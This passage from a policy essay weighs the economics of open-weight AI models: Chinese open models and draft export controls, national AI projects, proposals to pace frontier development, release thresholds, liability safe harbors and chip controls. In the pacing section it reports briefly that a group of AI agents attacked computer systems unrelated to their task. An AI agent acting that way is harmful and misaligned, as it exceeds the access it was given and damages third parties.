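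In *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the House Select Committee on China also examined whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. Its recommendations include a national effort to build American open models and a ban on Chinese ones in federal systems and contract work. By Raschka's count, a contractor that could use only American open models would fall back about 12 weeks. It could also pay for a closed model, so under the substitute rule the ban would cost the country fairly little for now. The cost would rise if American companies stopped publishing strong models.

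### What China earns from its open models

China's income from all this use appears to be small, though nobody seems to have published a total. The Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) compares the strategy to that of Google and Facebook, which gave away email and social networks and earned money from users' attention. The comparison is limited because Gmail's users keep returning to Google's servers, while a company that runs Qwen on its own servers sends Alibaba neither attention nor data.

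Sharma says Alibaba uses Qwen to draw customers to its cloud business, whose AI revenue helps justify spending about $17 billion a year on new data centers and equipment. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement, and the company's API income has reportedly tripled since the model came out. None of this shows how much of the money comes from abroad. The House committee says state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing help Chinese developers sustain their heavy losses.

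American companies, in turn, earn about $500 million a year by preparing training data for Chinese laboratories, according to a Forbes estimate cited in the House report. That would be about four times the combined revenue of Z.ai and MiniMax at their 2025 rates, although both companies' revenues have surely grown since.

China probably gains more from open models at home than abroad. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* argues that free models let Chinese factories, warehouses and robot makers adopt AI cheaply. In the earlier illustration, a country whose developer publishes a model gains overall if its own users receive more than two thirds of the total gain to users. China's threshold is likely lower, because its developers' models trailed the best closed ones and they couldn't have charged much for access.

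China may also have had help from closed American models. Three US security agencies concluded in September 2026 that six leading Chinese developers had copied abilities from American models on an industrial scale through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The agencies said the developers collected these answers through large numbers of fraudulent accounts. If they are right, some of the knowledge China gives away in its open models spilled over from American companies that had kept their weights private.

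### China's draft export controls

As Chinese models improved, Beijing grew warier of releasing all of them openly. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised China still allowed the release of such a capable model, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. The same month, Reuters reported that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

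On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them related to AI. The AI entries include the core technology of large language models, AI agents, computing clusters, chip design, and systems that write malicious code or find weaknesses in software. The commerce ministry said the vast majority of AI technologies would remain freely exportable. The table, based on Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), shows how the draft would treat different ways of supplying a model to foreigners.

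| Way of supplying the model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software | Not controlled |
| Small models on users' own devices | Not controlled |
| Technology already published | Not controlled |
| New exports of open-source technology | Could qualify for an automatic licence |
| A Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Could qualify for easier treatment |
| Installation on computers abroad | Can be restricted |

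The draft would protect most of what Chinese companies earn abroad, because selling API access would need no licence. It would cause more problems for companies that install private models on foreign customers' machines. Z.ai, which earns most of its money that way, also offers such systems to foreign governments, according to Sharma.

Exempting API access somewhat weakens China's AI export controls, because if Chinese companies could copy abilities from American models by collecting their answers, foreigners could do the same with Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests that the exemption lets developers keep expanding abroad while the government watches transfers of sensitive technology more closely.

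The main change for open release is that new models would need a government licence. Automatic licensing would place little burden on developers, but a government that issues licences can also start refusing them, perhaps only for the strongest models. The headline of DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) indicates that the draft is aimed at such models. A Chinese company's promise to publish its next model would then depend on the state as well as on the company.

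Part of the system took effect immediately, and since 16 October companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, including those already under way. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing an account linked to state television, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration for open releases and foreign licences by 22 October. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, during the public consultation. So the draft did not stop leading Chinese developers from publishing, at least in its first weeks.

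The consultation closed on 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final list by early December, and the registration rule applies until they do.

### Countries that build on others' models

Many governments pay for national AI models, often because they want one that works well in their own languages and that no foreign company can switch off. An index by the Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, listed 50 government-backed language model projects outside the United States and China as of January 2026. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the index's authors, reports that 40 of them disclose their method. Of those, 19 start from an existing open-weight model, 17 train a model from scratch and 4 do both.

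The 23 projects that use an existing model list 36 uses in total, because some combine several models. Five model families account for 35 of these uses.

| Model family | Country | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | United States | 14 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | France | 7 |
| Gemma (Google) | United States | 6 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | China | 5 |
| Whisper (OpenAI) | United States | 3 |

Chinese models thus had 14 percent of these uses, compared with 41 percent of downloads in the House report. The index goes further back in time, and government projects take longer to switch models than programmers take to try a new release. Four of the five Qwen projects began in 2025, one in each quarter. Two were in Thailand, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Uganda. All three governments have close or growing ties with the United States. The Emirati project, K2-Think, came out only months after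 the country announced a large data center project with American companies.

These counts don't measure money or use, so a model that serves millions counts the same as one that serves a single ministry. They also don't show how much a country saved by starting from someone else's weights, though it avoided most of the cost of training. A government could have good reasons to pay that cost anyway. Switzerland, Spain and the European Union all backed projects that train models from scratch. Consensus Drift found no new project built on Mistral's models after February 2025.

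Governments that benefit from open weights mostly release their own models' weights too. Of the 50 projects, 37 had released their weights (11 with some restrictions), another 6 had announced that they would, and 3 were clearly closed. Each release gives other countries one more model to build on, which makes any single supplier a little less important.

A project that depends on someone else's model risks losing access to later versions. In the spring of 2026, Meta said that Muse Spark was not suitable for open release in its current form, and Alibaba was also signalling a more closed approach. Consensus Drift warned that the supply of models for national projects might be shrinking. Meta published a later version in October, so the warning was partly premature, but a government choosing a model in May could not have known that.

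This risk matters more when switching models is expensive. Suppose that building on a Chinese model saves a ministry $1 million a year compared with the next best open model, and that switching later would cost $1.5 million. The Chinese model is the better choice unless the ministry thinks the chance that China will withhold the next version is above two in three each year. If switching would cost $10 million, that threshold falls to one in ten. In either case, the ministry would keep the version it already has, which lowers the risk further.

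Sharma thinks switching models is still cheap, and that a ministry that can move to an American model next quarter is not yet dependent on a Chinese one. She worries that switching will get more expensive as countries train engineers, adapt models and buy equipment around one Chinese model family. She points to Ethiopia, which in 2006 accepted $1.5 billion in Chinese credit for a telephone network from ZTE. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia had to split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power.

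Most claims about lost American influence are forecasts of this kind. Consensus Drift calculates that Chinese models could account for about a quarter of new government projects by the end of 2027 if Qwen keeps adding one every three months, but this projection is based on only four cases. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission expects wide use of open models to generate data that will improve Chinese models. That is plausible for Chinese factories that share their data with developers, but a foreign company that runs the weights privately sends no data back. None of these forecasts estimates how much the United States would lose, whereas the $130 billion in the New York Fed study is an estimate of something that has already happened.

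The United States' loss of influence would become a measurable economic loss if countries that adopt Chinese models went on to buy Chinese chips and cloud services instead of American ones. Malaysia announced a national AI system in 2025 that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips, but withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. DeepSeek has since designed a model around a number format meant for Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running on the day it came out. For now, though, Huawei has few chips to spare for foreign customers, so most countries that adopt a Chinese model will have to run it on American hardware.

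## Whether control survives open release, and at what price

In July 2026, people in the American AI industry published two open letters within four days. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), signed by more than 200 companies and organizations, asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". In the second letter, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international preparations to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as the programmer Simon Willison recorded. Pacing means slowing the improvement of the strongest models so that safety work can keep up.

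The two requests are compatible, since a country could slow the training of new models and still let companies publish older ones. OpenAI signed the first letter as a company, and its chief scientist signed the second. The signers also had commercial interests. Google and OpenAI supported open weights while keeping their own strongest models closed, and Nvidia, AMD and Amazon sell chips or computing power to people who run open models. Anthropic, which did not sign the open-weights letter, sells closed models. Scott (2026) argues in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that both letters point toward the same future.

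### Whether hoarding means falling behind

Some supporters of openness argue that anyone who hoards powerful AI will eventually be overtaken by rivals who share their models, because hoarders give up the wide use that funds training. In *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) makes the milder claim that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. The open-weights letter similarly proposes judging American leadership by how widely AI spreads through the economy.

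A company can withhold a model's weights and still sell access to it. Anthropic earns far more that way than either Z.ai or MiniMax earns from all its products. Anthropic loses some customers to cheap open models, but revenue from the rest funds its next model.

A company could also sell nothing and use its best model only to build the next one. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a hypothetical laboratory that spends 64 percent of its computing power on making models more capable and 19 percent on serving customers. If it stopped serving customers, it would have 30 percent more computing power for research. Research would speed up by less than that, because researchers can't run every experiment at the same time. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast.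 At that rate, 30 percent more would make it about 14 percent faster. The laboratory would give up all its sales, and without large reserves it soon couldn't pay for new chips.

A government can pay for hoarding out of taxes. In Anthropic's reply to the open-weights letter, Amodei warns that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. Withholding a model could reduce output only a little, because companies could still use slightly older ones. If the newest model would add 0.2 percent to the output of a $30 trillion economy, withholding it for six months would cost $30 billion. The hoarding argument is therefore convincing for a company that stops selling AI for years, but much weaker for a company that sells access or for a large state.

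Leavy (2026) makes a similar argument against slowing down in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, a response to Amodei's essay calling for pacing. Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down, because it has about nine times China's AI computing power and can keep using AI widely while it slows research.

In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of computing power used for capabilities research falls from 64 percent to 19, and the share for customers rises from 19 percent to 51. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. If the American laboratory made this change and the Chinese one kept using 64 percent for research, both would have about the same amount of computing power for research. The American laboratory's lead would stop growing but wouldn't necessarily shrink, and its customers would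 have 2.7 times as much computing power as before.

Parrack considers the objections that Chinese laboratories might pool their computers or get many more American chips, either of which would make the calculation too optimistic. But going fast has drawbacks too. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

### Restricting what rivals already publish

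Restricting a capability that rivals have already published reduces output and prevents little harm. Amodei used this argument against a proposal to ban American companies from using Chinese open models. Attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so the ban would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping attacks. The open-weights letter adds that restrictions could drive innovation overseas.

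The argument doesn't apply to capabilities that nobody has published. Until open models catch up, usually within three to eight months, a closed developer can still decide who uses its new capabilities. How much this helps depends on what defenders can do in the meantime. A software company can find and fix many flaws in a few months. Amodei worries more about biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defense takes years. A delay of a few months would help much less there.

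Restraint by the leading developers can also slow the open models that follow them. In *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put America's lead over China at about four to eight months. They estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers learn from American models and algorithms. *America First*, an August 2026 essay, also argues that slowing American laboratories would slow open models elsewhere. If defenders needed nine months to prepare for a new capability, the current lead might be too short, but a year would be enough.

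Lifland and colleagues think an agreement with rivals could provide much more time, years and potentially decades. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and prepare ways to verify compliance.

It is unclear whether Beijing would agree. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and ensuring "security and controllability" in a single speech in July 2026. China's draft export controls, published three months later, suggest he meant both. Amodei thinks at least limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible, because it is in China's interest too.

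### Openness and concentrated power

The open-weights letter warns that a few closed models would let a few providers control critical technology. The 30 signers of Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*, including the Nobel laureate Claudia Goldin, expect open AI to help new companies enter the market and challenge established ones. They also mention charities that can't afford closed models or can't justify paying for an untested use.

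The economists say these benefits would come "for very low cost", but they give no estimate and acknowledge a vigorous debate about misuse. They compare AI to encryption, which governments once feared would help criminals but which made online commerce possible. The comparison shows that early fears can be exaggerated, but it is little help in judging how much harm to expect from AI, because encryption mainly protects information, while an AI model can also carry out an attack.

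How widely open release spreads power depends on who has the computers to run the models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per parameter, so a single copy needs at least 18 Nvidia H100 chips just to hold its weights. Many businesses can rent that many chips, but only a few companies and states can run a million copies.

Suppose a company owns a share of the world's AI computing power and has a closed model that does more work per chip than any model available to others. The table shows the company's share of all AI work before and after it publishes the model's weights, assuming everyone uses all their chips.

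| Company's share of computing power | Share of AI work if its closed model is twice as productive | If ten times as productive | After it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 10% |
| 30% | 46% | 81% | 30% |
| 60% | 75% | 94% | 60% |

Publishing a model removes the advantage of having a better model but leaves the advantage of having more chips. It therefore makes the most difference when a company with few chips has a far better model, and much less when one company or country already owns most of the chips. According to Parrack, if the United States and China had equally good models, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers because it has more chips.

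Owners of computing power also do faster research, so they are likely to have the next model first. Open weights do protect smaller users from losing access or having to pay much more, but they protect attackers in the same way. According to the letter, wide access should help defenders. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely and wants tests to settle the question for each kind of danger.

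A related disagreement arose in an online debate over whether Western countries should have a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. Critics feared that a single project would give the rest of the world less access and so less power. One commenter replied that capabilities mostly spread anyway and that people could wait a few more years. The critics answered that a massive imbalance, even a brief one, makes totalitarian rule more likely. If they are right, publishing a model after two years could be too late to prevent the harm, even if the economic cost of waiting is small.

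AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and make nearly all AI research public, but keep the model weights in guarded data centers. Dozens of companies could then catch up. The policy researcher Séb Krier objected that officials would decide which research to allow and would limit computing power, creating "state-administered scarcity rents", meaning extra profits for whoever is allowed to own the scarce chips. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that public research would let outsiders see the evidence behind a ban. That would help expose bad decisions, but it wouldn't remove the extra profits, which come from the limit on chips.

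### A promise to publish and a later pause

A promise to publish every model makes a later pause much harder. The open-weights letter and Amodei both accept that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them. People can keep using a published model whatever its developer decides, but a government may still be able to make companies pause the training of stronger models.

danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, relies on this distinction. The blogger wants governments to stop frontier development but sees no need to ban open models, because self-improving AI would require enormous computing power that smaller laboratories don't have. The author works for a company that serves open models, though the argument doesn't depend on that. It holds as long as training needs large data centers that governments can find. It gets weaker as the published models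 get closer to the frontier, because each new release gives more organizations a good starting point.

A pause is also harder to arrange when more organizations have to take part. If each independently has a 95 percent chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 86 percent with three organizations and 36 percent with twenty.

A promise of immediate publication would also conflict with most proposals for pacing AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun speeding up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face's. Amodei thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Under the paper's plan, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, companies in democratic countries would agree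 on limits, and governments would then seek a global agreement.

Lifland and colleagues describe four ways for the US government to slow its own companies:

- Temporarily stop all improvement of frontier models.
- Require companies to spend, for example, 70 percent of their computing power on customers and 25 percent on safety research whose results they publish.
- Let AI help with AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
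- Set a maximum level of risk and have independent assessors enforce it.

The publication rule in the second option slows progress through openness. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would pay for all of it and then have to share the results with its competitors. Bostrom worries that sharing results weakens the incentive to do research, but here that effect is an advantage.

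*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Among other measures, it proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger new model to improve future models. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day period that Anthropic agreed to try would, if kept up, delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. For comparison, Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of computing power from January 2027 would cause a delay of about a year.

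If a company published a new model on launch day, foreign rivals could use it for their own research immediately, while the company itself would have to wait 90 days. The waiting period would then slow the companies that obeyed it and help the others. A promise to publish later would avoid this, as long as the developer kept the weights private at least until the waiting period ended.

Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, proposes almost the reverse, a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. He argues that the largest companies would shape any more complicated regulation to protect themselves, and that his law would slow frontier AI development while avoiding this. The law probably would slow development, because developers might not be able to charge enough for a model to recover the cost of training it.

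However, Gold's law would not apply to models that companies use only internally. A company could keep its strongest model to itself and sell the software or medicines the model designs. The law would then reward companies for withholding their models and concentrate the strongest AI in a few of them, without stopping the misuse of models already published.

### Publishing after a delay

Several designs try to keep some control and still provide open models. The table compares them with immediate publication of everything.

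| Design | Control it keeps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish after a fixed delay | Full control until the date, then none | Users wait, and the developer loses later sales |
| Publish only below a danger threshold | Control of models that fail the test | Testing, and safe models withheld by mistake |
| Legal safe harbor | Influence over testing before release | Victims may bear harms the developer would have paid for |
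| Export controls on chips and machines | Some influence over rivals' training and scale of use | Lost sales for suppliers |

The length of the delay determines how the cost is divided between developers and users. If a model's revenue falls 13-fold a year, as in the earlier table of delays, publishing the model after a 90-day wait would cost its developer up to about 53 percent of that revenue, and publishing after nine months up to about 15 percent. But users would gain little from a nine-month-old model, as with xAI's releases, and the developer would by then have little control left to lose.

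A fixed publication date can also fall at a bad time. Suppose a developer promises to publish each model nine months after launch, and governments then agree to a two-year pause in training. The best existing model would become public during the pause, even though the pause might be meant for studying it. xAI's rule of opening each model only once the next was ready would avoid this, because no new model would arrive to trigger publication. But customers could rely on it less, since the developer could delay publication by delaying its next launch.

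A better compromise might be for the developer to promise to publish the model by a certain date unless an independent evaluator finds a specified danger. Customers could still plan around the date, and the developer couldn't cancel the release just because the model was selling well. The evaluator would need access to the model before publication, which Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators would provide.

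### Publishing below a danger threshold

A threshold for dangerous capabilities lets companies publish most models and withhold the few that could do serious harm. Amodei supports mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Özcan and colleagues proposed staged release, which also makes openness depend on evidence about risk.

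Publishing only the models that pass a safety test is better than keeping every model closed only if the test catches enough of the dangerous ones. Suppose 5 percent of new models are dangerous. Compared with keeping a model closed, publishing a safe one adds 4 units of value and publishing a dangerous one subtracts 200. Publishing everything then loses an average of 6.2 units per model. If a test catches 90 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly rejects 20 percent of the safe ones, publishing only those that pass gains about 2.0 units per model. With the same rate of wrong rejections, the test must catch at least 70 percent of the dangerous models to be better than keeping every model closed, or 97 percent if publishing a dangerous model subtracts 2,000 units.

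Testers also have to remove a model's safeguards before testing it. Amodei mentions research on training models in separate modules, which might let a developer leave dangerous knowledge out of the weights it publishes. If this worked reliably, a release threshold would cost much less, because developers could still publish part of a model that failed the test.

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold to decide which duties apply to open models. A developer doesn't have to prepare the usual technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on its general-purpose model if it releases the model free of charge, publishes the weights and information about the design, and licenses anyone to use, change and share it. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

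The exemption from preparing documents doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open. The Act therefore gives smaller open models an advantage without prohibiting larger ones.

Computing power is easy to measure but is only a rough sign of how dangerous a model is. As training methods improve, models below a given computing limit become more capable, so the limit has to come down to keep covering the same abilities. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, but once the weights are public, the order would mainly affect companies that obey the law.

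American proposals focus more on stopping releases in advance. In December 2026, the publication Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Congress had three major proposals before it, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others.

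A regulator with the power to block models could block a closed model at any time but would have to block an open one before publication, so an approval rule such as the MONITOR Act's matters far more for open models. An American regulator couldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, though it could tell American companies not to host it. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start, more than twice the longest estimate of the frontier gap, so open models would probably match the best closed models of December 2026 well before the measures took effect.

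A separate bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would temporarily pause advanced AI development. danielms supports such a pause on frontier development and would leave open models alone. This would preserve the value of models already in use, but output would grow more slowly because nobody could train better ones.

### A legal safe harbor

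The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbor for open weights, a rule that would protect companies from lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. The aim is to help American developers compete with the Chinese laboratories whose models have become the usual choice.

The economic case is that the developer of a free model receives little of the benefit but could have to pay for all of the harm. Suppose publishing a model earns its developer 5 and gives users 10. Without testing, the expected harm is 20. Testing costs 1 and lets the developer reduce this to 6.

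| Legal rule | What the developer does | Net gain to the world |
|---|---|---|
| Liable for all harm | Doesn't publish | 0 |
| Not liable for any harm | Publishes without testing | −5 |
| Not liable if it tests | Publishes after testing | 8 |

Under full liability, the developer would lose 2 by releasing even a tested model, so it would withhold a useful model. A safe harbor gives the developer a reason to test and publish. But if users gained only 1 instead of 10, the developer would still publish under the safe harbor, and the world would lose 1. The safe harbor's conditions therefore have to exclude models whose remaining dangers outweigh their benefits, which again raises the problem of setting a threshold.

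Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, and that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz agrees, but both think liability alone is not enough. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so the threat of lawsuits does too little to deter the largest harms. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would create another problem for open models if it applied to copies that other people had altered, because the original developer can't monitor or correct them.

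### Controls at points other than the weights

Governments can also let companies publish weights while restricting access to things that are harder to copy, such as chips. Amodei wants the United States to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to prevent smuggling. Anthropic made a similar case in its scenarios for 2028, where tighter controls help democracies establish a commanding lead. Mowshowitz lists the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills as ones Amodei supports for restraining China.

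Chip controls slow the training of rival models and limit how many copies of any model a rival can run, including American open models. They don't control who uses a published model, and a small group that needs only one copy can rent the chips or buy them in another country. The controls are therefore more useful against a rival army or laboratory than against a criminal gang. Their cost falls mainly on suppliers such as Nvidia.

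Amodei also wants to stop industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. Stopping it would extend the period in which a closed developer's restraint has any effect. The open-weights letter supports government action against unlawful copying but warns against broad restrictions, because many developers legitimately use one model's answers to train or test another. Such restrictions could also require customers to prove their identity or limit their usage, and they would not prevent distillation from open models, which anyone can run in private. China's draft controls also leave room for distillation because they exempt API access.
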